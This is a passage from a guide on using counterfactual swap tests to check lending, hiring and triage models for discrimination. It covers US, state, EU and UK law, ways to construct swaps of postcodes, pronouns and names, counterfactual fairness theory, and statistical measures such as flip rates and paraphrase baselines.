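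Some industry lawyers treat disparities as relevant to intent. One industry group told the CFPB that parts of a disparate impact case could serve as evidence of disparate treatment, for example when a lender adopts a neutral policy for a discriminatory reason. Others asked the CFPB to declare that statistical imbalances alone can never prove disparate treatment. The CFPB declined and left the question to the courts.

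Under *Feeney*, knowledge alone probably does not prove intent. The lender is in danger when it also has no plausible reason for its decision, so the signed standard has a legal use. If the file shows that the lender named flood risk beforehand, found that it did not explain the effect and launched anyway, a court may reasonably ask what the real reason was. The same test result looks much less damaging if the lender investigated, found another legitimate cause and documented it before launch.

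Regulation B protects some test results from government agencies and from applicants who sue, so that lenders are not discouraged from testing. The protection covers voluntary tests of compliance that create information the lender's loan files do not contain. Swapped applications arguably create such information, but an analysis of past approvals does not. If a test shows that a violation is more likely than not, the lender must take corrective action, and it loses the protection if it launches the model unchanged. Lawyers should determine whether a planned test qualifies before anyone runs it.

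### Fixes meant to help a group

The word "advantaging" in the new commentary may also expose a lender to the charge of intending to advantage Black applicants if it changes its model because the old one approved too few of them.

Some fixes are plainly unlawful for a US lender. Lowering the approval threshold for one racial group uses race directly. Adding a neutral-looking bonus, such as points for applicants from certain districts, is also unlawful if the lender chose it because it tracks race. The April rule bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for special credit programmes. Previously, they could require participants in these programmes to share a characteristic such as race or sex.

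Removing an input is harder to classify. Read literally, the commentary covers neutral criteria that work as proxies, and a lender that deletes the postcode uses one fewer of them. But the CFPB's reasoning is broader. It objects that fear of disparate impact claims pushes lenders to examine applicants' protected characteristics and to change outcomes that nobody intended, which it regards as a form of racial balancing. A critic could make the same complaint about a lender that compares ten models and picks one because it narrows the racial gap.

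Opponents of the rule told the CFPB that credit is unlike university admissions, because a loan to one applicant does not take a place from another. A model can therefore approve additional creditworthy borrowers in one group without disadvantaging anyone else. This argument is strong when the change to the model corrects an error, such as overstating the risk of lending to renters. It is weaker if the lender has limited funds, or if the new model denies some applicants whom the old one approved.

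It also matters when a lender fixes a model. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because too few Black candidates had scored well enough. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of the candidates who had passed. But the majority also said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. By analogy, a lender is in a much better position if it repairs a model before launch than if it withdraws approvals afterwards. *Ricci* was an employment case, however, and courts have not yet said how far it applies to choosing between credit models.

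Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may keep estimating the demographic effects of their policies, partly because other laws require them to. The CFPB declined, saying that such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it has neither the authority nor the expertise to tell lenders how to comply with other agencies' laws or with state law.

In practice, the safest fix removes an influence that has no permitted route, applies the same rule to every applicant, and is made for a reason that would still hold if the racial effect were reversed. Dropping postcode because it added nothing once the model included flood risk meets the last condition, but dropping it to raise the approval ratio to 0.8 does not, even if the resulting model is the same.

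### Laws that still look at effects

The change to Regulation B does not affect the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. Disparate impact claims remain available under the Act because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows them. HUD (2026) proposed in January to remove its own disparate impact regulations and leave interpretation to the courts. In August it reopened comments and added a proposal for organisations that receive its funding. Finalising these proposals would change what HUD enforces, but borrowers could still sue under the Act.

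Postcodes are easier to justify in a mortgage model than in a model for unsecured loans, yet the mortgage model's effects now face closer scrutiny under federal law.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act governs employment discrimination, and Congress amended it in 1991 to provide expressly for disparate impact claims. Federal enforcement has retreated here too. The National Law Review (2026) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission dropped its pending disparate impact cases in 2025. An employee who is denied a promotion can still bring a private disparate impact claim. An employer whose model lowers scores for the word "she" also faces a disparate treatment claim, and no agency has abandoned that theory of liability.

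In its August 2026 *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces ECOA against some lenders, says it will no longer bring disparate impact claims in any context. It will still pursue intentional discrimination, including cases where a neutral policy is a pretext, and it notes that the statement does not override state law.

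The FTC also criticizes common ways of measuring disparities. It describes the method of inferring a person's race from their surname and address as "dodgy". Lenders outside the mortgage market often have no better data, because Regulation B generally stops them from asking applicants about race. The FTC also considers the four-fifths rule suspect. This long-standing rule of thumb from employment treats an approval ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. A lender that uses these methods should expect a federal agency to question its figures, but a state regulator may question a lender that hasn't measured disparities at all.

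Several states have moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. AFSA, a trade association of consumer lenders, reports in its *September White Paper* (2026) that Illinois and New Jersey have acted to preserve or strengthen disparate impact liability in lending, while a similar effort stalled in Delaware. New York's financial regulator has told lenders that disparate impact still applies under state law, which Mondaq's *NYDFS Says Disparate Impact Remains in Effect* contrasts with the CFPB's position. Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that fourteen state attorneys general issued joint guidance in September saying they will keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections. A lender that operates nationally will therefore probably still have to test for disparate impact.

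New York's July 2024 insurance guidance is unusually specific about how insurers should test outside consumer data or AI that they use to price policies or select customers. They should check whether the data act as a proxy for a protected class and whether the model has disproportionate adverse effects. If the model has such effects, the insurer should look for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation, then search for a less discriminatory variable or method and document that search. The guidance does not bind lenders, but it is a usable template for a launch file.

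Colorado's AI law is harder to plan for because lawmakers kept negotiating its contents after passing it. The 2024 version required companies that use AI for lending, hiring and similar decisions to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which it defined to include unlawful differences in impact as well as treatment. The definition excluded a company's own testing to find or prevent discrimination, so running a swap test could not itself be a violation. Lawmakers then postponed the start from February to June 2026 to allow more negotiation. Summaries of the 2024 version may be out of date, so the current statute is a safer guide for anyone lending in Colorado.

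### Earnest and the school default rate

In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, in a case about a proxy. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's model for refinancing loans had used the cohort default rate of the applicant's school, which is the share of its former students who default on federal student loans. This allegedly gave Black and Hispanic applicants lower approval rates and worse terms.

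*Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company*, an article by the law firm FBT Gibbons, lists further allegations that Earnest failed to test its models for disparate outcomes, let underwriters override the models without proper controls, and gave applicants inaccurate or vague reasons for denials. The settlement ended the matter before any court decided whether these allegations were true.

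The cohort default rate is the student-loan equivalent of a district's default rate. A swap test could replace one school's rate with another's and count the decisions that change. The test would not show that Black and Hispanic applicants more often came from schools with high rates, and without that fact there is no disparate impact case. To establish it, the lender would need to know or estimate the race of real applicants.

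If underwriters can override the model, as they allegedly did here, applicants may be treated differently even when the model passes a swap test. Regulation B's commentary similarly notes that scoring systems generally treat applicants objectively, but that disparate treatment can arise when someone combines a score with individual discretion. The lender should therefore run some swapped applications through the whole process, including underwriter review.

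The allegation about testing matters most for a launch decision. A lender that avoids testing for fear of creating evidence of intent under federal law may give a state attorney general evidence of negligence. Which risk is greater depends on the state, but testing is fairly clearly the safer choice for a lender with customers in Massachusetts.

### The European Union and Britain

Under European law, liability for discrimination does not generally depend on intent. The law distinguishes direct discrimination (treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic) from indirect discrimination (applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a group without adequate justification).

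A case from Bulgaria shows how a district can stand in for ethnicity. An electricity company put meters six or seven metres up in a neighbourhood where most residents were Roma, saying this would prevent tampering, but put them at less than two metres elsewhere. In *CHEZ* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that this could be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons connected with ethnic origin. Otherwise, it could still be indirect discrimination unless the company justified it. The woman who complained ran a shop in the district and was not Roma, but the court allowed her to rely on the law because the measure harmed her along with her neighbours.

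The EU's AI Act classes systems as high-risk if they help to decide promotions or assess people's creditworthiness, except for those that detect fraud. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Act allows providers to use sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose, under strict conditions. It does not require a swap test or set a permitted flip rate.

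These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The ban on discrimination comes from older equality laws, so the proposal gives lenders no extra time to comply with it.

Britain's Equality Act 2010 follows the same division between direct and indirect discrimination (Northern Ireland has separate legislation). British courts have dealt with proxies for decades. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of state pension age swim free. That age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so when Mr and Mrs James were both 61, she swam free and he had to pay. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, although the council only meant to help pensioners, because using a pension age that differed by sex amounted to using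 sex itself.

A postcode never follows race that closely, so a British court would normally treat its use as a question of indirect discrimination. The lender would have to show that using it was a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The Supreme Court ruled in *Essop v Home Office* (2017) that claimants do not have to explain why a rule disadvantages their group. The case concerned a promotion test that older and ethnic-minority civil servants passed less often for reasons nobody could identify. The ruling helps anyone challenging a model, whose inner workings may be just as obscure. It also limits the value of a swap test as a defence, because proving that a model ignores postcodes does not answer a claim that the model as a whole puts a group at a disadvantage.

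### What a swap test can prove in each place

| Jurisdiction | What the law forbids | What a swap test can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, credit generally (ECOA) | Different treatment because of a protected characteristic. Since July 2026, Regulation B covers neutral criteria only if they are intentional proxies | That the model responds to a stated characteristic or a suspected proxy | Why the lender chose or kept the input |
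| United States, mortgages (Fair Housing Act) | Different treatment, and unjustified disparate impact | That a particular input changes decisions, which helps to show cause | The gap between groups of real applicants, or that a better model exists |
| United States, employment (Title VII) | Different treatment, and unjustified disparate impact | That "he" and "she" get different results for the same review | What the employer intended, or how real promotion rates differ |
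| Massachusetts and other states with disparate impact rules for lending | Different treatment, and unjustified disparate impact, whatever federal agencies enforce | That a proxy such as a school's default rate affects decisions | Which groups the proxy harms, and by how much |
| New York, insurance | Outside data or AI that discriminates unfairly or unlawfully | Which variable to investigate | That the insurer has compared groups and searched for alternatives |
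| European Union | Direct discrimination and unjustified indirect discrimination. The AI Act adds duties to check for bias | That the model responds to a characteristic, as part of the bias checks | That the data are sound or the use of a proxy is justified |
| Great Britain | Direct discrimination and unjustified indirect discrimination | Different treatment by stated sex or race, with no need to prove a motive | Group disadvantage, or whether an input is proportionate |

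## Building swaps of location, pronouns and other details

There are at least four ways to change an applicant's postcode, and they can give different results for the same model. Someone who lived in another district would probably also pay a different rent and travel a different distance to the bank, so the tester has to decide which of these differences to include in the swap.

### Four versions of one applicant

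Suppose an applicant for an unsecured loan lives in a northern district, and the tester wants to know what the model would do if the address were in the south. A typical rent is $1,200 a month in the north and $1,600 in the south, where everyone lives within two miles of a bank branch. With invented numbers, the four versions might look like this:

| Field | Original | Single field | Linked fields | Matched applicant | Causal model |
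|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | North | South | South | South | South |
| Monthly income | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,050 | $4,000 |
| Monthly rent | $1,100 | $1,100 | $1,600 | $1,450 | $1,500 |
| Miles to branch | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Branch visits last year | 16 | 16 | 16 | 25 | 32 |

If changing only the postcode changes an ordinary credit model's decision, the model must be responding to the postcode itself. The test is weak evidence about location in general, since the model may still infer the district from the rent or the branch. The swap can also produce an applicant who could not exist. Nobody in the southern district lives five miles from a branch, so the training data contains no such applicant and the model's output may be arbitrary. Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, raise the same problem about flipping an applicant's race but not their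 zip code in a segregated city.

Changing the linked fields as well shows what would happen to someone with the circumstances that usually go with a southern address. This version is more believable, but a flip is harder to interpret. The applicant now pays $500 more in rent and has less left for repayments, so a denial might be sensible. Running the postcode and the rent separately, then together, helps show which one matters. Testers can also easily miss a link, as this one did by leaving the branch visits at 16.

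Matching compares real people instead of invented ones. Popoola and Sheppard match each person in their data with the member of the other group who has the same recorded outcome and the closest financial details. They ignore zip codes and other likely proxies when choosing the match, and they can drop anyone whose nearest match is too different. A lender could pair northern and southern applicants this way to check whether it treats similar people alike.

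Matched people still differ in many ways, including some that nobody recorded, so a different decision does not show that the postcode caused it. Dropping people without a close match can also remove those whose circumstances are most specific to their district. A lender learns whether someone repays only if it approved them, so "the same outcome" is hard to establish for rejected applicants. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge this last limit and do not claim that their matches are true causal counterfactuals.

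Their results show why match quality matters. They compared how much each input contributed to the predictions for two matched people. On a German credit dataset, an ordinary model gave 68% of people the same prediction as their match but with noticeably different contributions, which they call hidden bias. They also created artificial data in which creditworthiness depended only on financial details. An ordinary model predicted creditworthiness almost perfectly on this data but still showed hidden bias for 39% of people. Imperfect matching probably explains some of this. Even the closest match on ten financial details can be quite different, and income will contribute differently to the predictions for two people with different incomes even if the model is neutral.

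The last construction uses a causal model, which is a set of equations for how the fields influence each other. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, describe three steps. Suppose the lender believes that

branch visits = 30 − 4 × miles to branch + personal habit

1. Work out what is particular to this applicant. Sixteen visits from five miles away implies a personal habit of +6.
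2. Make the change. The distance is now one mile.
3. Recalculate whatever the change affects. The applicant would make 30 − 4 + 6 = 32 visits.

The rent works the same way. The applicant pays $100 less than is typical in the north, so in the causal version they pay $100 less than is typical in the south. The linked-fields version lost this $100 difference because it used the district's typical rent.

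This construction comes closest to what people usually mean by "the same person, living somewhere else", but its accuracy depends on the equations. If people who dislike banks choose to live far from them, for example, moving this applicant closer would not produce 16 more visits. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect experiment cannot fully confirm the equations.

### Why flipping a field is not a causal counterfactual

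Kusner and colleagues call a prediction counterfactually fair if it would be the same had the person belonged to a different group. In symbols, for a person with characteristic a and other details x:

P(Ŷ<sub>A←a</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ<sub>A←a′</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Ŷ is the prediction, A is the protected characteristic and U is everything about the person that A does not influence. The arrow means setting A to a value and letting everything A influences change accordingly. U stays fixed because both sides concern the same person.

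Their best-known example is an insurer that predicts accidents from the colour of a car. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to choose red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars too, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. To put invented numbers on this, let A be 1 for members of that group and 0 for others:

redness of car = 2A + aggressiveness

If a driver from the group has a car that scores 5 for redness, the driver's aggressiveness is therefore 3. One model uses only colour and predicts half the redness score. The other uses colour and race and predicts redness − 2A, which equals aggressiveness.

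| Model | Original prediction | Only the race field flipped | Race changed through the causal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Colour and race | 3 | 5 | 3 |

The colour-only model passes a test that flips just the race field, because race is not one of its inputs, while the model that uses both race and colour fails. Changing race through the causal model reverses both results. In the other group, this driver would have chosen a car with a redness of 3, so the colour-only model was predicting extra accidents because of the driver's race. The second model's prediction stays the same because the changes in race and colour cancel out.

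A US lender could not use the second model because it takes race as an input, but the first is the kind of model that wrongly passes a single-field test.

Matching gives the wrong result in the same example. Suppose two drivers, one from each group, have cars that both score 5. Their files look identical apart from race, but the driver from the group that likes red cars has an aggressiveness of 3 and the other has 5. A fair and accurate model should give them different predictions, which a matched test would report as bias.

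A causal counterfactual test can also fail a model that works properly. *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (2020) describes a transport department that predicts accident rates from driving ability when it issues licences. Severe visual impairment is a disability, and therefore a protected characteristic, but it also makes people worse at driving. In the counterfactual, an impaired applicant can see well and drives better, so the prediction changes and the model fails the test, even though hardly anyone would want the department to ignore driving ability.

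The remedy is to keep the actual values of fields on routes that the written standard permits. Kusner and colleagues offer a version of their definition that does this. A lender that accepts rent as a real expense would leave this applicant's rent at $1,100 and let the branch visits change.

For most launch tests, it makes sense to start with the single-field swap, which takes little work and directly checks a limit on how the model responds to the postcode. The linked-fields version should follow, because it can expose a model that infers the district from other fields. Matching is a useful check against real applicants. A full causal model is worth building only if the standard also limits influence through other fields and someone who knows the data is prepared to defend the equations.

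### Changing every word that gives the detail away

In a written review, every word that reveals the employee's sex is the equivalent of a linked field. For example, a review might read, "Mr Hale finished his audit early. Clients trust him, and he coached Anna until she was promoted. He returned from paternity leave in May."

Pronouns are the easiest detail to swap, but a simple find-and-replace often gets them wrong. "His" and "him" both become "her" here, but in the other direction, "her" must become "his" in "her audit" and "him" in "clients trust her". The "she" in the example refers to Anna and should stay. Switching to "they" also changes verbs, from "he was" to "they were", and in languages such as French, many adjectives must change to agree.

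"Ms" is the closest match for "Mr", because "Mrs" also suggests that the employee is married. Job titles such as "chairman" need the same attention.

Facts are harder to swap than pronouns. If paternity leave becomes maternity leave, the reader may assume a longer absence, so the swap would also test the effect of time away from work. One solution is to write "six weeks of parental leave" in both versions. If the employer wants to know how the model treats maternity leave, it should test that separately.

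*Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) notes that earlier work mostly dealt with short texts or texts containing one identity word, and it proposes changing several words together. Even a short sentence can need more than one change. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) give the pair "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", where changing only the first word would leave a strange sentence.

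A language model can draft such rewrites, but someone should compare the two versions word by word. Rewriting tools tend to tidy up other phrases too, and then the swap no longer tests only the pronouns.

### What else a name signals

Names are convenient because one word can suggest a person's sex or ethnicity, but it suggests other things too. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, cite studies in which names common among Black Americans led people to form beliefs about social class and criminal records. Names also go in and out of fashion, so replacing Dorothy with Jayden changes the applicant's apparent age as well as sex.

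A name can also fail to send the intended signal. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, describes how the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names for a well-known résumé experiment. They started with birth records, then surveyed people about which race each name suggested. Maurice and Jerome were disproportionately Black names in the records, but respondents did not see them that way, so the economists left them out.

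A tester who uses only one pair of names cannot separate the effect of sex or ethnicity from whatever else those names suggest. It is better to use perhaps ten names per group, spread across social classes and generations, and to report the result for each name. If one name causes most of the flips, the model is probably reacting to something particular about that name. Swapping names within a group is also a useful control, alongside the paraphrase baseline, because it shows the effect of changing the name without changing the group.

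### Separate name and pronoun swaps in EQUITRIAGE

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, applied this approach to emergency triage. They wrote 9,368 short case descriptions from the records of a Boston hospital and asked five language models to rate each from 1 (most urgent) to 5. They left 22 cases unpaired, such as testicular and ovarian complaints, because changing the patient's sex made no medical sense. They paired each of the other 9,346 with a version that changed the patient's sex and first name, choosing the new name from a pool for the same race.

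The share of pairs in which the rating changed ranged from 9.9% (GPT-4.1-Nano) to 43.8% (Nemotron-3-Super). However, much of this may be instability. In another condition, Young and Matthews removed the name, age and sex from the prompt, which should have left the two versions of each case identical. Nemotron still rated 63.5% of the pairs differently, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so for 11.9%, compared with 12.0% when the details were included.

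The direction of the changes is better evidence of bias. When DeepSeek rated the man and the woman differently, it gave the woman the less urgent rating 2.15 times as often as the man. For chest pain, the woman got the less urgent rating 91 times and the man 10 times. With name, age and sex removed, the overall ratio fell to 1.00, as one would expect if the remaining differences were random. Gemini-3-Flash also gave the woman the less urgent rating more often, with a ratio of 1.34.

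They then tested the parts of the swap separately in these two models. In DeepSeek, changing only the stated sex and pronouns gave a ratio of 1.57, while exchanging the name for another of the same sex and race produced no clear tilt (1.02). In Gemini, changing only the stated sex and pronouns gave a ratio of 1.00, and the tilt against women appeared only when the name changed too. A hospital that changed only the stated sex and pronouns would have detected DeepSeek's bias but underestimated it, and would have missed Gemini's.

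The Gemini result is less certain than the DeepSeek one. Young and Matthews ran Gemini's separate swaps through a different provider from its main test, which may partly explain why these swaps changed 18% to 19% of ratings while the full swap changed 11.7%. When they sent 500 identical cases to Gemini twice, only 0.4% of the valid pairs differed, but both runs used the second provider, so they don't show whether switching providers affects ratings.

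Splitting a swap can also create odd combinations. Changing the stated sex but not the name produced patients such as "Keisha, 59-year-old male", and a model may react to the mismatch. A pronoun test works better if both versions use a name that suits either sex, such as Alex.

### When the right answer changes

Some swaps are grammatical but should change the model's output. In a study by Garg and colleagues, a baseline model for detecting toxic comments rated "Some people are gay" as 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" as 2% likely, which is a fault. But a good model should rate "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" differently, because only the first is a common insult. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals.

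Treating these pairs as failures can make a model worse. Garg and colleagues trained a model to give nearly equal scores whichever identity word appeared. Among test comments containing such words, it got 83 wrong that the baseline had classified correctly. One of the researchers judged that 27 of those 83 had an asymmetric counterpart, compared with none of the 20 baseline mistakes that the model corrected. This was one person's judgement, but the pattern makes sense because a model that has learned to ignore the word "gay" will miss insults that depend on it.

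To reduce the problem, they focused on comments that human raters had labelled non-toxic, because most versions of a harmless comment with another group's name should be harmless too. They also used simple artificial sentences whose toxicity did not depend on the identity word. Neither method works for everything. They point out that a harmless comment about "black power" can become toxic when the phrase is changed to "white power".

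Performance reviews contain similar cases. Swapping the gendered words in "She was the first woman to run the plant" gives "He was the first man to run the plant", which probably no longer records an achievement. The tester should remove such sentences from both versions, or put the pair in a separate set with a written note of how the answer should change. Sex-linked medical complaints also belong in such a set.

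### Can anyone change only a person's race or sex?

According to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025), researchers widely regard experiments with matched applicants as the gold standard for detecting discrimination. Issa Kohler-Hausmann and Lily Hu argue that the idea behind these experiments is mistaken. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), Kohler-Hausmann argues that calling something discrimination both describes it and judges it wrong, so measuring cause and effect cannot be enough to establish it.

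Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to treating sex as a trait separate from its social effects, like having size 8 feet. In the Berkeley admissions diagram, sex influences which department people apply to, and analysts assume they can change that link without changing what "sex" means. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what it means to be a woman in a particular society. Without them, only a physical feature remains, and treating people differently because of it would be irrational but not the distinctive wrong of sex discrimination.

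Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue in their 2024 article that even an applicant's perceived race can't be changed in isolation, though experiments are commonly defended as doing only that. They cite research in which people were more likely to interpret a push as violent if they thought the person pushing was Black. The observers did not perceive the push separately from the person's race. So a researcher who chooses names to cancel out differences in apparent class is deciding whether class is part of what people perceive as race, or which kinds of unequal treatment count as discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not say that testing is impossible, but they want researchers to state and defend these assumptions.

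Weinberger gives the best reply, using an example that Kohler-Hausmann invented. In an imaginary society, Royals wear purple capes and everyone else steps off the pavement for them. Being a Royal is a social status, so putting on a cape does not make someone a Royal. But if a researcher puts a cape on someone who is not a Royal and people step aside, the researcher has shown that they treat apparent Royals differently, without having to define royalty or explain what is wrong with the custom. Similarly, a résumé experiment changes a signal of race without changing the applicant's race. Garg and colleagues also say that they change words in a text and not anyone's identity.

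This reply is enough to justify the measurement in a launch test, as long as the conclusion is equally modest. A swap can support the claim that the model recommends promotion less often when the review says "she", but not the claim that sex accounts for 4% of the model's decisions.

Weinberger discusses a man whose employer fires him for being married to a man. If a tester changes only the employee's sex, the employee becomes a woman married to a man, and she would have kept her job. If the tester also changes the spouse's sex, the employee becomes a woman married to a woman, and she would have lost it. No experiment can determine which comparison is the right test of sex discrimination. A tester faces the same choice when a review mentions an employee's husband, and should run both versions and report the results separately.

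The reply applies less well to postcodes, because Weinberger limits the argument mostly to cases where someone detects a person's race, and says that discrimination through indirect proxies is more complicated. A credit model may penalise a district without anything that amounts to perceiving race, so the swap measures only the model's response to the postcode.

### Checking pairs before the test

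Reviewers should reject bad pairs before seeing the model's answers, since otherwise they may be tempted to find fault only with pairs where the answer changed. Ideally, two reviewers check a sample independently and compare their decisions. Reviewers should record how many pairs they rejected and why, because the results no longer cover those cases.

Reject or repair a pair if:

- Anything differs between the two versions that is not on the written list of intended changes.
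- The edited file contradicts itself, such as a "he" who took maternity leave.
- The combination of details does not occur among real applicants, such as a five-mile trip to a branch in a district where everyone lives within two.
- Another detail still reveals the original value, such as the name of a branch or a men's football team.
- A pronoun now refers to the wrong person.
- The edit has changed a word used in another sense, such as "straight" in "a straight answer".
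- The new name does not clearly signal the intended group, or suggests a very different age or class.
- The swap changes a fact that properly affects the decision, such as the length of an absence or the rent.
- The right answer differs between the versions. Move these pairs to a separate set and write down the expected change.
- Two matched applicants differ by more than the limit set in advance for income, debt or another relevant detail.
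- A value in the edited file comes from a causal equation that nobody has agreed to defend.

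## Measuring whether the effect is real and how large it is

Suppose an employer has 1,000 pairs of performance reviews that have passed these checks. Each pair has a "he" version and a "she" version. Half of the original reviews were about men and half about women. The employer also prepares a paraphrase of each original, a harmless rewording that changes about as many words as the pronoun swap does. The model reads every version and recommends "promote" or "not yet". With invented numbers, the results are:

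| Change to the review | Decisions that flip | Direction of the flips |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun swap | 62 | 44 against "she", 18 against "he" |
| Paraphrase | 55 | 29 lose the promotion, 26 gain it |

When swapping the pronoun changes the decision, the version with "she" gets the worse decision more than twice as often as the version with "he". An employer who only counted flips would miss this, because the swap changes decisions about as often as a paraphrase does.

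### Four measures of the same swap

The flip rate is the simplest measure. With N as the number of pairs:

flip rate = pairs whose two decisions differ / N = 62 / 1,000 = 6.2%

The flip rate counts every flip equally, so it doesn't show who loses. It also leaves out changes in the model's confidence too small to change the decision.

The net effect keeps the direction. If b is the number of employees promoted only as "he" and c the number promoted only as "she":

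net effect = (b − c) / N = (44 − 18) / 1,000 = 2.6 percentage points

This is the gap between the promotion rates of the two versions, so flips in opposite directions cancel.

Some models also give a probability, p, for each answer. The tester can then measure the score change, usually in log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

score change = average of (log-odds for "she" − log-odds for "he")

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) preferred log-odds to plain probabilities because probabilities understate favouritism when approval is already likely. If a model approves a case with 95% probability, a favoured group has little room to do better. An increase of 1 in log-odds would raise a 50% probability to 73%. The average change in log-odds can still hide changes in opposite directions, and a large change may alter no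 decisions if the model is very sure about every case.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence, or JSD, measures how far apart the model's two sets of probabilities are in each case:

JSD = ½ Σ P(k) log₂[P(k) / M(k)] + ½ Σ Q(k) log₂[Q(k) / M(k)]

P(k) and Q(k) are the probabilities of answer k before and after the swap, and M(k) is their average. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. If a swap lowers the probability of "promote" from 95% to 85%, the decision doesn't flip, but the log-odds fall by 1.2 and the JSD is 0.021.

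Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is never negative, so changes in different cases can't cancel out. This makes it good at detecting that a swap has an effect. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, it reliably detected moderate effects that the flip rate almost always missed. But it doesn't show which group gains, and few people could say whether a JSD of 0.021 is large.

JSD and log-odds also require the model's probabilities, which aren't available for some commercial models. The tester can estimate these probabilities by asking for the same decision many times. The flip rate and net effect are the most useful figures for the launch decision because they are based on counts of people.

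### Comparing a swap with a harmless rewording

Yang and colleagues tested whether a gender swap changes a model's answers more than a paraphrase does. They used 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, in which the patient's gender should not matter. With a small (8-billion-parameter) version of DeepSeek-R1, swapping the gender changed 14.9% of the answers, compared with 14.1% for paraphrasing one sentence.

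That difference had a p-value of 0.27, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about 27% of the time if the swap had no more effect than a paraphrase. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if p is below 0.05. A larger, 70-billion-parameter version of the model changed 7.4% of its answers after the swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase (p = 0.038). The larger model changed its answers less often overall but showed a small extra response to gender.

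The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the swap. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 60% of the text instead of 5%, the flip rate on one medical question rose from 6% to 14%. A two-word pronoun swap would therefore look harmless when compared with a heavily paraphrased review, while a swap that rewrites much of the text would look worse than it is when compared with a tiny paraphrase.

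To match the lengths, they counted the tokens (words or parts of words) that the swap changed and prompted a language model for a paraphrase that changed the same share. If the result was off by more than half a percentage point, they prompted it again, up to 50 times. For a swap that changed one token out of 58, the matching paraphrase turned "a somewhat intense ache" into "a fairly intense ache".

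Yang and colleagues then used matched paraphrases to re-examine MedPerturb, a study that had found medical models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. They made four kinds of edit to 100 patient descriptions: swapping gender, removing it, adding hesitant phrases such as "maybe", and adding colourful language. Two Llama models answered three yes-or-no questions about each patient's care, and applying five measures to each combination of edit, model and question gave 120 tests. The gender edits never had a significantly larger effect than the paraphrase. Only five tests showed such an effect, all for colourful language with the smaller model.

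The method can detect large effects. When Yang and colleagues asked the models whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's. But 100 patients is a small sample, and the MedPerturb tests measured the size of the changes, not their direction. The results undermine the earlier finding of gender sensitivity, but they don't show that the models treat men and women alike.

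### Why repeating the same prompt is not enough

A simpler control is to give the model the same text several times and count how often its answer changes. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Instability Floors* with six models making clinical decisions about invented patients. Depending on the model, the decision differed in 2.5% to 23.7% of repeat comparisons. Young and Matthews' triage models also rated identical cases differently.

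How often a model gives inconsistent answers depends on its settings. Taking the majority of five answers removed 39% of one model's inconsistency. Setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose its most likely answer, removed all inconsistency in three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own machines. A model hosted by an outside company still gave inconsistent answers at that setting. An employer should measure inconsistency with the settings it will use after launch.

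Repeating a prompt shows only how random the model's answers are, because the wording never changes. Yang and colleagues compared repetition with paraphrasing as controls on MedPerturb, drawing ten answers to each prompt. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than repetition did. In 12 of those 14, the edit's effect did not differ significantly from that of a paraphrase. The two comparisons used different statistics, which may explain some of the drop from 14 to two, but an employer that relied on repetition alone would probably blame gender for effects that any rewording would produce.

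Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a paraphrase may slightly change the meaning, especially in a medical note. When it does, the paraphrase baseline is too high and can hide a real effect. Matching also usually fails for heavy edits. Only 43 of 196 paraphrases came within the half-point limit when an edit changed more than 20% of the text.

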